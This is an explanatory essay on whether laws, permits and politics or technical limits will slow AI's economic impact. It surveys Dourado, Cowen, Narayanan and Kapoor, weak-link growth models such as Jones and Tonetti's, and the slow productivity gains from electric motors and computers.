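# Institutional and Political Bottlenecks on AI-Driven Change, Compared with Technical Ones

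## What does it mean to say that institutions, not intelligence, will limit AI?

Many economists, political scientists and computer scientists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change the world more slowly than the technology would allow. They think permits, regulation, weak governments and the difficulty of getting many parties to agree will hold AI back however capable it becomes. The disagreement is about which step is the bottleneck, meaning the step that sets the pace of the whole process, so that speeding up the others gains little.

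By late 2026 AI systems had proved famous conjectures in mathematics and were writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, but measured productivity growth had hardly changed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour worked rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. According to CME Group figures, the annual rise was 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, so the latest number is within the recent range. Growth in the third quarter alone was faster, at an annualised 3.6% according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but quarterly figures vary too much for one to be conclusive. It is also unknown what growth would have been without AI.

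### Four kinds of limit

Suppose a county wants a bridge and asks an AI system to design it. Several quite different things could then hold up the bridge.

| Kind of limit | What ends the delay | In the case of the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A more capable or more reliable AI system | The AI misjudges how the riverbed will settle, and engineers have to redo its calculations |
| Physical | More equipment, materials or energy, or simply time | The steelworks has a backlog, and concrete needs weeks to harden |
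| Organisational | A firm or agency that rearranges its own work, staff and equipment | Three offices of the highway department check the drawings one after another, out of habit |
| Institutional | A change in a law, permit, public decision or agreement among many parties | The county needs an environmental permit and the consent of forty landowners |

An institutional limit is also political when organised interests keep it in place, for example if a ferry company lobbies against the permit.

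Any delay can be classified by what would end it: a better model, more equipment or time, a reorganised firm or agency, or a changed public decision. If a bridge needs one year for design, four for permits and land, and two for construction, and each stage waits for the one before, it opens after seven years. If AI cuts the design stage to a day, the bridge opens after about six years, and further improvements in AI design could save at most one more day. Halving the time for permits and land would save two years.

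Some delays are harder to classify as technical or institutional. Suppose a law requires a licensed engineer to check and sign every drawing, which takes months. The limit is institutional, because the engineer would still have to sign even if the AI model improved. But legislators presumably wrote the rule because bad designs kill people, and a long record of faultless AI designs might persuade them to repeal it. Better technology would then have ended an institutional delay indirectly, through a public decision. Much of the argument over AI is about how often this happens and how many years it takes.

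### Three statements of the thesis

The economist Eli Dourado made this case early, sector by sector, in *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023). He starts from the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Dourado thinks the remark still holds. His measure is total factor productivity, whose growth is the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. If output grows by 3% and extra workers and machines account for 1.7 points of that, total factor productivity has grown by 1.3%. In the United States it grew quickly for a while between 1995 and 2005 and has done badly since, even as smartphones spread.

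His explanation is that computers did not ease the main constraints in the largest industries, and only large industries can change the total much. In housing, the biggest driver of cost in major cities is land-use policy, which residents and local politicians fight over. Dourado had expected the internet at least to break the hold of American estate agents, but in 2023 they still took nearly 6% of the price of most homes. In energy, better software helps engineers find resources and design turbines, but anyone who wants to build a power line or a geothermal plant on federal land faces years of reviews and lawsuits. The constraints in transport include a ban on supersonic flight over the United States that was then fifty years old. In health, the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, and Dourado blames most of the increase on dysfunction in the industry.

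His one exception is media, which he expects AI to transform because media companies need no environmental review and the US constitution protects what they publish. But media is perhaps 2% of the world economy.

Most of these delays are institutional by the sorting test. Clinical trials are a mixed case, since drug companies could presumably fix some of the dysfunction themselves. Nearly all the examples are American, and Dourado notes that English-speaking countries pay unusually high prices for urban transit, which suggests that some limits may not apply in other countries. A different objection came from a reader commenting on *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a discussion page on the forum LessWrong, who argued that one fast-growing industry might be enough to speed up growth, even if Dourado's four industries stagnated. The reader estimated that the semiconductor industry would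 become the main driver of faster growth by around 2040 if it grew by 30% a year, and by around 2030 if it grew by 100% a year.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, makes an argument that relies less on government. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) starts from the old observation that when some sectors become more productive, their output gets cheaper, and the sectors that do not improve take up a growing share of the economy. Economists formalise this as the weak-link model, in which one essential task with low output caps the total. Much of American output already comes from slow sectors that the government runs or subsidises, and Cowen doubts that they will use AI well any time soon. He also argues that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the pace of new medicines would depend on how fast the US regulator approved them. In other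 cases, he adds, the obstacle may be a shortage of energy or staff who hate AI.

Cowen also borrows the O-ring model, in which a team's worst performer determines its output. Where people and AI work together, the worst performer will soon be the person, so a smarter AI will add little. This organisational limit lasts only as long as the person stays in the process. Cowen allows for that in part by exempting specialised calculations that AI does alone. His forecast depends on how much of the economy could come to resemble those calculations, which he doesn't address.

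Cowen forecasts that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth, though he calls this a guess. *The economic impact of AI* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, had put the figure at a quarter to a half. He argued there that the rise of Korea, China and India had brought an enormous number of educated minds into the world economy, yet American growth was no faster afterwards than it had been in the 1960s. He also notes that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, and that American growth has stayed near 2% a year through almost everything. Cowen admits that he cannot explain why growth has been so steady, and an unexplained pattern is a weak basis for predicting what a new kind of technology will do.

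An extra half point of annual growth makes less difference than Cowen suggests when he writes that compounding makes the world very different in a few decades. After thirty years, an economy growing at 2.5% a year is about 16% larger than one growing at 2%. The effect would also be very hard to see in the data. American productivity growth changed by a full point between 2023 and 2024, twice the effect he predicts, so we would expect the flat figures of 2026 whether Cowen is right or AI is adding nothing.

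Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the fullest version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which are general-purpose technologies that most of the economy uses and that prompt further inventions. They divide the path from laboratory to society into stages. Invention is a new method, such as a better language model. Innovation is a product based on it. Diffusion is the spread of that product into use, which may require firms to reorganise and laws to change. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example in which someone builds a new model, someone else turns it into a research tool for lawyers, and many law firms then have to adopt the tool.

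Each stage has its own speed limit. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours because losing a million practice games does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved by repeatedly driving and collecting data, but this took over two decades because a car cannot safely learn by crashing. Much of the knowledge in an office is not written down, so the learning may have to be repeated in each firm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades.

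Narayanan and Kapoor insist that faster progress in the laboratory would not change this. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they told readers who had come to favor their view after a disappointing model release that they had misunderstood it, and that a breakthrough the next day should not count against it either. The guide also warns against assuming that people use the AI tools they have access to. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. The pace at which people learn to use such tools is fairly predictable, but Narayanan and Kapoor are less sure about institutional reform. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

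### Are the limits a bad thing?

The three accounts agree that a more capable model will not by itself transform the economy, but they disagree about whether this is bad.

Dourado treats the obstacles on his list as failures, and he wants people to do the "grueling, messy, human work" of removing them through politics. Cowen is mostly making a forecast. He is impatient with the drug regulator, but many of his bottlenecks are part of human nature, which no reform would change. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) reproduces a list he gave to The Economist: energy, human stupidity, regulation, data and institutional sluggishness. Only some of those are strictly institutional limits.

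Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the limits are good. Their guide says the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. When a hospital regulator makes a developer prove that a diagnostic tool works, the rule is meant to cause the delay. They extend this argument to safety, but acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt anything.

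They do not favor delay for its own sake, and they warn that some existing rules may be too burdensome. They also argue that regulation and diffusion are not opposites. A US law of 2000 gave electronic signatures legal force, which helped online commerce to grow. Small drones spread quickly after the US aviation regulator issued clear rules for them in 2016. In both cases a public decision to write a rule ended the delay, which fits the definition of an institutional limit. In nearly all of Dourado's examples, ending the delay requires repealing a rule. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama instead emphasizes state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do.

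### Two rival views

Some critics find the figures for 2026 unsurprising because they think the models are still the limit. A firm can't yet let a system run unsupervised if it does the task correctly only most of the time. If an AI agent gets each step of a hundred-step job right 99% of the time, it will finish without a mistake about 37% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy per step, that rises to about 90%. On this view, firms are sensible to wait, and use could climb steeply after a modest gain in reliability, without any change in the law. Narayanan and Kapoor accept more of this position than their slogan suggests. They describe a "capability-reliability gap" as a major barrier to useful agents, and under the sorting test, a delay that ends when the system becomes more reliable is technical.

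The other group thinks that sufficiently capable AI will get round the barriers. Davidson, a researcher who models how AI could speed up growth, takes the example of manufacturing and distributing vaccines. An advanced AI could direct workers in real time to coordinate them better, and recruit and train new ones. More speculatively, it might soon design robots for the physical work. These are plausible ways past organisational limits and some physical ones, but they don't get a vaccine approved. The argument therefore also depends on governments relaxing their rules once the gains are large enough, or on the work moving to places with laxer rules, and those are claims about politics.

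This side has a better argument from history. In a January 2025 podcast episode, the host, Patel, asked Cowen about a farmer in 2000 BC who hears that growth will one day be many times faster. The farmer could also have listed bottlenecks, and he would have been wrong. Cowen answered that he and the farmer would agree that faster growth was going to take a long time. His reply is fair, but he concedes that growth can become much faster and disputes only when.

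This depends on whether AI is comparable to electricity and the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the Princeton essay, calls the picture of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong". Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are assuming the similarity, and will keep doing so until specific evidence counts against it. In a footnote to their guide, they say that AI that improves itself would make them more likely to be wrong.

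A capability takeoff is a rapid rise in what AI systems can do, while an impact takeoff is a rapid rise in how much AI changes the economy and society. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Heretical thoughts on AI* pointed out that Dourado's argument is only about impact. The same is true of the arguments made by Cowen, who is optimistic about the models, and by Narayanan and Kapoor. Critics who blame the models expect impact to follow soon after reliability improves. Those who think AI will get around the barriers expect a capability takeoff to cause an impact takeoff, but they seldom say how long that will take. The combination of famous proofs and 2.1% productivity growth is consistent with any of these accounts if the lag between capability and impact is long enough.

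## Why can one slow step hold back a whole economy?

For a single project whose steps follow one another, the effect of a slow step is a matter of arithmetic. If one part of the work takes up a share p of the total time, and that part becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the part of the schedule that stays the same, and p/s is the time the sped-up part still takes, as a share of the original schedule. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who reasoned this way in 1967 about computers with many processors.

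An imaginary tram line needs 12 months of design followed by 48 months of approval and building. Design's share of the total time, p, is therefore 0.2. If AI makes design ten times faster, the line opens after 49.2 months, a speed-up of 1.22. If AI makes design a hundred times faster, that falls only to 48.1 months. The speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 1.25. Doubling the pace of approval and building instead would save far more time, giving a speed-up of 1.67. Real projects are a little more flexible, since a builder can order rails while a permit is pending, and AI may help with the paperwork as well as the drawings.

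Unlike a single project, an economy has thousands of projects running at once. Suppose every tram line waits four years for a decision, but the agency can consider any number of applications at the same time. If cheap design doubles the number of applications this year, the number of approvals doubles four years from now. The wait delays this growth but doesn't reduce it. If instead the agency can decide only fifty cases a year, it will approve no more than fifty, however many applications arrive. A long wait can also do lasting damage if each project has to learn from the one before, because working on many at once then doesn't help.

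### What infinite productivity would be worth

To get from projects to total output, economists use a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use one in which output Y depends on how much of each of many tasks gets done. Leaving aside some terms for the importance of each task and for general efficiency, it is

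Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the rest and σ is 0.3, firms use only about 3% more of it relative to the rest, so its share of their spending falls. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest one is a weak link that caps total output.

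With two tasks and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). With two units of each task, output is 1. With twenty units of the first task and still two of the second, output is 1.82. With an infinite amount of the first, output is 2.

Within each task, by contrast, people and machines are interchangeable. A firm uses whichever is cheaper, and automation is the switch from people to machines.

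Now suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at some of the tasks, and that those tasks used to account for a share c of all costs. In a competitive market, a task's share of costs equals its share of the sum inside the bracket. Because the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, the terms for the automated tasks shrink to zero as their output grows without limit. A fraction 1 − c of the sum is left, and raising that to the outer power gives the ratio of new output to old:

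(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only 0.9%. They assume that cognitive work is half of all labour, which makes it a third of GDP. Automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise output by 19% (they print a factor of 1.18, but the arithmetic gives 1.19). If AI took over tasks that account for 95% of costs, output would be 3.6 times as large. The table shows how much these results depend on σ.

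| Tasks with infinite productivity | Share of costs | Output multiplies by, at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At σ = 0.5 the formula reduces to 1/(1 − c), which is the limit from the tram example with costs in place of time. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the slides for a May 2026 talk, that infinite software would make us just 2% richer. That is correct at σ = 0.5, but at σ = 0.3 the gain is less than half as large. At σ = 1 no task is essential, and infinite productivity in a single task would make output infinite.

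These one-off rises in the level of output are more encouraging than they look. A 19% rise spread over twenty years would add about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, more than Cowen's guess of half a point. A rise to 3.6 times over thirty years would add more than four points a year.

The 19% also leaves out any work the displaced office workers go on to do, because the formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did the work as well as the people already there, labour in those jobs would double. With σ still at 0.3 and no extra capital, the total gain would then be about 48%. That is too high, since few accountants have the skills to do an electrician's work, for example, but the true figure presumably lies between 19% and 48%.

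### How good is the case for a low σ?

Nobody has measured σ directly at the level of tasks, but economists have estimated how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a value of 0.3 from a survey of those estimates, and values between 0.4 and 0.7 from two more recent papers. All these figures include the effect of tasks moving from people to machines, so σ itself should be lower. The blog Bayesian Investor, discussing what appears to be a later draft, gives σ as 0.2, which would cut the gain from cognitive work to 11%.

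Their other evidence is the share of national income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are everywhere. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as we would expect if σ is below 1. But the decline would fit a σ of 0.75 as well as one of 0.3, and for cognitive work the gain would be 19% at 0.3 and more than a tripling at 0.75.

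Jones uses an everyday example in an article abstract reprinted in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (Taylor, 2026). A desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but the owner is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide which calculation to run.

### Baumol's string quartet and the O-ring

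The shrinking share of computers is one half of the Baumol effect, the observation behind Cowen's forecast. The other half is that whatever fails to improve becomes more expensive. The best-known example, which the economist William Baumol gave in the 1960s, is the string quartet. It needs as many players for as many minutes as it did two centuries ago. Factory workers each produce far more than they did then and earn higher wages, so musicians' pay has to rise too, and concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

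In the formula, when σ = 0.3, doubling the output of cognitive work raises total output by 14%. Multiplying it by ten raises the total by 18.9%, almost as much as infinite productivity would. Cognitive work then accounts for about 0.2% of costs instead of a third, so improving it further adds almost nothing to total output. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) concludes that growth may depend less on what we are good at than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

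Cowen borrowed the O-ring model from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 work. It is about quality rather than quantity. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the name to the defective gasket involved in the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer multiplies the chances that each worker performs a task properly, much as in the earlier example of an AI agent with a hundred-step job. If ten workers each succeed 90% of the time, the product comes out right 35% of the time. If AI makes nine of those tasks perfect, the figure rises to 90% and stays there until the tenth improves.

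The tenth worker is also more valuable now, at least until AI takes over that last task. Eliminating that person's mistakes would have raised the success rate by only four points at the start, but would now raise it by ten. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) find in *O-Ring Automation* that partial automation can raise workers' incomes for this reason. They warn that the usual indices of a job's exposure to AI, which average the risk across its tasks, will overstate job losses.

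### Automation since 1950, and two futures

Jones and Tonetti try to estimate from American data how long the last tasks will take to automate, though their numbers have changed from draft to draft. In the draft of March 2026, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate the extent to which machines performed each one in each decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

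Switching a task from a worker to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. They also calculate that if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. The Baumol effect would have limited the gains from improving machines on a fixed set of tasks.

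These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, the minimum lead of machines over people implied by the data drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the lost growth at σ = 0.1 falls from 87% to 57%. Jones and Tonetti had warned in their January draft that the use of ChatGPT was the key "weak link" in their results. That draft put the lead at 5 points or more and found that nearly all growth was lost.

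In their projections, machines also take over research tasks, so automation produces ideas and the ideas produce better machines. Their cautious scenario assumes that AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the March draft, this makes income per person in 2060 only 13% higher than it would be with steady 2% growth. Jones's May slides have slightly higher numbers, with growth rising through 2.3%, 2.6% and 3.0%.

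In the fast scenario, machines across the whole economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in the March draft exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, while Jones's slides put the later figure at 13%. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, but the result shows that nothing in the equations limits growth once the last weak link is gone. The scenario starts from growth of more than 4% in 2020, about twice the long-run American rate, so it does not describe the country's actual path.

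The scenarios differ in how strongly automation and ideas feed back into each other. Jones and Tonetti summarise this feedback in one number. Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if the number is below 1 and keeps accelerating if it is above 1. The number is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. Even 0.95 implies that growth eventually reaches 19% a year, but only after a very long time. With feedback of 2.06, a simple equation without the detail about tasks would reach infinity in about 23 years. The full model takes about 40 years, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the difference to weak links.

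The dates are much less certain than the mechanism. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarised a February talk in which Jones and Tonetti put infinite income about two centuries away under full automation. The date of 2060 comes from their March draft, which calibrates the model to the computer industry. In the cautious scenario, whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them for ever makes almost no difference for 75 years. We therefore could not tell from decades of ordinary growth figures which of these futures we were in.

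Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, also find that automation slows as it nears completion, using a different model in which machines learn tasks from data. Even when all tasks are eventually automated, each halving of the share left to people takes longer than the one before.

### Why do two estimates for the next decade differ so much?

A forecast can be low for reasons other than weak links. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the following decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year with an estimate of 0.7 points.

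Acemoglu's calculation multiplies three numbers. AI can affect about a fifth of the tasks in the economy. Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to use AI in a little under a quarter of those, or about 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves roughly 14% of costs on these tasks. The product is about 0.7% over the decade. The elasticity σ does not appear because it hardly matters for changes this small. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains low estimates like this by the small share of tasks that firms can profitably automate. It adds that the evidence on cost savings comes mostly from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, so the savings on harder ones may be smaller.

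Aghion and Bunel question the inputs. Their figure requires the product of the three numbers to be about ten times larger, and faster adoption alone isn't enough. Even if firms used AI in every task that Acemoglu counts as exposed to it, his other two numbers would give only about 0.3 points a year. The rest of the gap has to come from AI that can do more tasks or save more on each. Both are technical improvements, and Acemoglu's figures for them came from research on AI systems from 2023 and earlier, which could do far less than those of 2026.

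The share of tasks in which adoption is profitable is harder to classify as technical or institutional. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), which models a rapid spread of AI, lists several costs that keep firms from using AI for everything it can do. Some, such as checking the output and fitting AI into existing systems, are technical or organisational, while liability is legal. The share reflects all of these costs together, so we can't tell from it how much of the delay is institutional.

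Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that forecasters disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress.

### Would the slow tasks stay slow?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its building blocks ten years ago. One of Coey's objections is that the model assumes a new idea improves machines across all tasks in fixed proportions. Anyone who could automate an expensive bottleneck would make a fortune, so inventors would aim at those tasks.

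The Baumol effect strengthens this objection because slow tasks take up a growing share of spending, which increases the reward for automating them. But inventors have had the same incentive since 1950, so the historical rate of automation already includes the results of their efforts to target slow tasks. Care for the elderly, for example, has long been expensive, yet no machine can do it. Coey's argument therefore depends on AI making this targeting more successful than it was in the past. That seems likely for problems that more research can solve, but much less likely where the obstacle is a rule that inventors can't change.

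Coey also doubts that the deeper parameters of the model will stay fixed, and names two that govern how research spending turns into ideas. AI might help scientists recombine earlier work or choose better experiments, and either would strengthen the feedback. The same doubt applies to σ, because estimates of it come from modest price changes, and using them to predict the effect of infinite productivity is a very long extrapolation. A firm that can hire almost free digital labour might redesign its business to do without a slow task altogether, as online shops did with most of their sales assistants. There is no good evidence yet that σ is rising, and the falling share of income going to computers is evidence against a rise during the internet era.

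A third suggestion is to add digital workers, which firms could accumulate by investing in AI and put to work on any task. The model already counts AI as capital, so the new element would be the workers' ability to do any task. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines are progressively worse at tasks near the end of the queue, but a digital worker that can learn anything might do the last task about as well as the first. Adding such workers would in effect bring forward Jones and Tonetti's own scenario of full automation. Coey adds that people and AI often do a task together, so better AI could speed up the person at the bottleneck instead of replacing them. The model excludes this possibility because it treats people and AI as interchangeable. Coey concedes that proposing such extensions is much easier than building them.

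Bayesian Investor accepts most of the framework but disputes the rate of automation. The blog's author expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around the end of this decade, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than double the 13% in Jones's fast scenario. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show such a change. But the forecast extends a trend in cognitive tasks to physical ones, and the author has little direct evidence for that step beyond some promising research on robot dexterity.

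The formula applies to any scarce task, whoever or whatever performs it, so the author's further claim that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour is only partly right. The author expects, in the same post, that limits such as energy will remain after 2030. If energy were the weak link, a low σ would hold back output just as much.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which models how research sectors contribute to one another's progress. In their model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. Both sides can therefore accept the mathematics of weak links and still disagree about how long the bottlenecks will last.

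### Treating a permit as a task

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the slow tasks are slow because people do them. Their examples of work that may stay human for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. The limit on these tasks is technical rather than institutional, because a sufficiently capable robot would end the delay. Taken literally, the best-known model of weak links therefore supports the view that AI's own shortcomings are the constraint. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) mentions political change as a possible O-ring, but only in passing.

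The model supports the institutional thesis only if its tasks include approvals. The simplest case is a law that reserves a task for people. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* lists such rules among the limits on how much of the economy AI can automate. Jones and Tonetti's equations can include these rules without being changed, because the task stays with people however good the machines become. In the scenario where people keep 3% of tasks forever, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

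A law can also fix the output of a task directly. Suppose a city issues 1,000 housing permits a year from a planning office that costs $5 million to run. Permits are a trivial share of the economy when measured by that budget, and the formula would predict almost no gain from an unlimited supply. But if a permit adds $200,000 to the price of a plot, the permits are worth $200 million a year, forty times the cost of the office. Scarcity value is the right measure of c here, because using costs assumes competitive markets, and a quota violates that assumption. Estimates based on ordinary cost shares could therefore badly understate the cost of some institutional limits.

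Approvals can also speed up more suddenly than other slow tasks. Human skill at a task improves by a fraction of a percent a year in this model, but a city council can abolish its quota in an afternoon. Housebuilding would then expand until it met the next limit, perhaps a shortage of electricians. The smooth curves in the simulations are a poor guide to such changes, which might come next year or not for forty years.

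Jones and Tonetti's figures may already include some institutional drag. Their accounting has a residual covering everything except better machines and better workers, which they set at −0.6% a year when calibrating the simulations. They suggest misallocated resources as one possible reason for a negative residual. Increasingly restrictive rules could cause such misallocation, though the data don't identify the cause. The simulations let this drag fade slowly to zero. In the March draft's cautious scenario, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, so the fading could explain a good part of the acceleration over those decades, though not the much faster growth that comes later.

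## What slowed electricity, computers and nuclear power?

Jones and Tonetti fit their model to the pace at which machines have taken over tasks since 1950, but they do not ask what set that pace. We need the histories of particular technologies to answer that, since they often show what people were waiting for and what ended the wait.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The best-known of these histories is "The Dynamo and the Computer", a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David. Economists at the time wondered why computers were not raising productivity. David replied that an observer in 1900 could have asked the same about the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. Thomas Edison had opened his New York power station in 1882, yet in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery.

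In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned from morning until night, even when few machines were in use (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*), and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

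The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. During the 1890s some factories began to use group drive, which gave each cluster of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Unit drive, with a motor on every machine, spread last. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines, mainly because it often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive.

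Replacing the engine alone achieved little, because power was a small part of a factory's costs. Fuel for generating electricity was 0.5% to 3% of production costs. Even group drive typically saved only 20 to 25% of the coal, which would cut total costs by less than 1%. The large gains came from removing the shafts, which let managers arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had often got 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. Satisfied customers were probably the most likely to report, but that would not explain a gap as wide as the one between 1% and 20%.

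The table combines the motor capacity that Atack and Bateman give in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* with Devine's totals for all factory power.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power driving factory machinery | Share of motor capacity running on purchased electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 37% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% |
| 1919 | 53% | 57% |
| 1929 | 78% | 64% |

Productivity growth sped up only near the end of this period. For about three decades, total factor productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999), it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Output per unit of capital, which had halved since 1879, rose by half in those ten years. David estimated in 1990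 that the spread of motors statistically accounted for about half of the acceleration.

Some of the early delay was technical, because electric motors before 1885 usually had less than one horsepower. But most of the later delay was organisational. Firms owned steam-age plants that still worked, and scrapping them for a better layout did not pay. They waited until they needed new buildings, and many built them in the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good.

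Politics did play a part, although no law had prevented factory owners from installing electric motors. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, as large regional utilities took over from small local plants. David and Wright attribute this partly to political changes that let utilities answer to state regulators instead of town governments. Factories turned to purchased power in the same years (right-hand column of the table). War and then legislation also ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s the real hourly wage in industry was 50 to 70% higher than a decade before. Expensive labour gave employers a stronger reason to redesign their factories, so we can't credit the whole surge to motors.

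### Computers and the J-curve

Solow made his remark about computers in 1987, during a long slowdown in productivity growth. American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. The paradox is that growth was so slow while firms were buying huge numbers of computers.

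Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, assesses the main explanations for the paradox. The simplest is that computers made up too small a share of the country's capital to add much to growth. If computers earn 1% of national income and their number grows by 20% a year, standard growth accounting attributes 0.2 percentage points of growth to them, which is hard to detect among other changes. Dourado's explanation, that computers did little for the largest industries, is similar.

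David argued that firms needed time. Productivity grew faster from 1995 to 2005, which seemed to support his explanation, but the faster growth did not last.

In "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out how such a wait would affect productivity statistics. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to invest in new procedures, training and ways of organising work. Statisticians mostly do not count these investments as output when the firm makes them, or as capital when the firm uses them later.

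A hypothetical firm has 100 staff, who cost $10 million a year and make goods worth $10 million. It adopts new software, which for simplicity is free. For two years, ten of the staff stop making goods and redesign the firm's procedures around the software. In the third year they go back to their old jobs, and with the new procedures the firm makes goods worth $11 million.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 |
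|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | $10m | $9m | $11m |
| New procedures produced, which statisticians miss | 0 | $1m a year | 0 |
| Measured productivity | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| True productivity | 100 | 100 | 107 |

Measured productivity first falls by 10% because the work of the ten redesigners isn't counted as output. Later it is too high because the new procedures, which cost the firm $2 million, aren't counted as an input. If interest and wear on that investment come to 15% a year, the firm's true inputs are $10.3 million, so the real gain is about 7% instead of 10%. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like a J.

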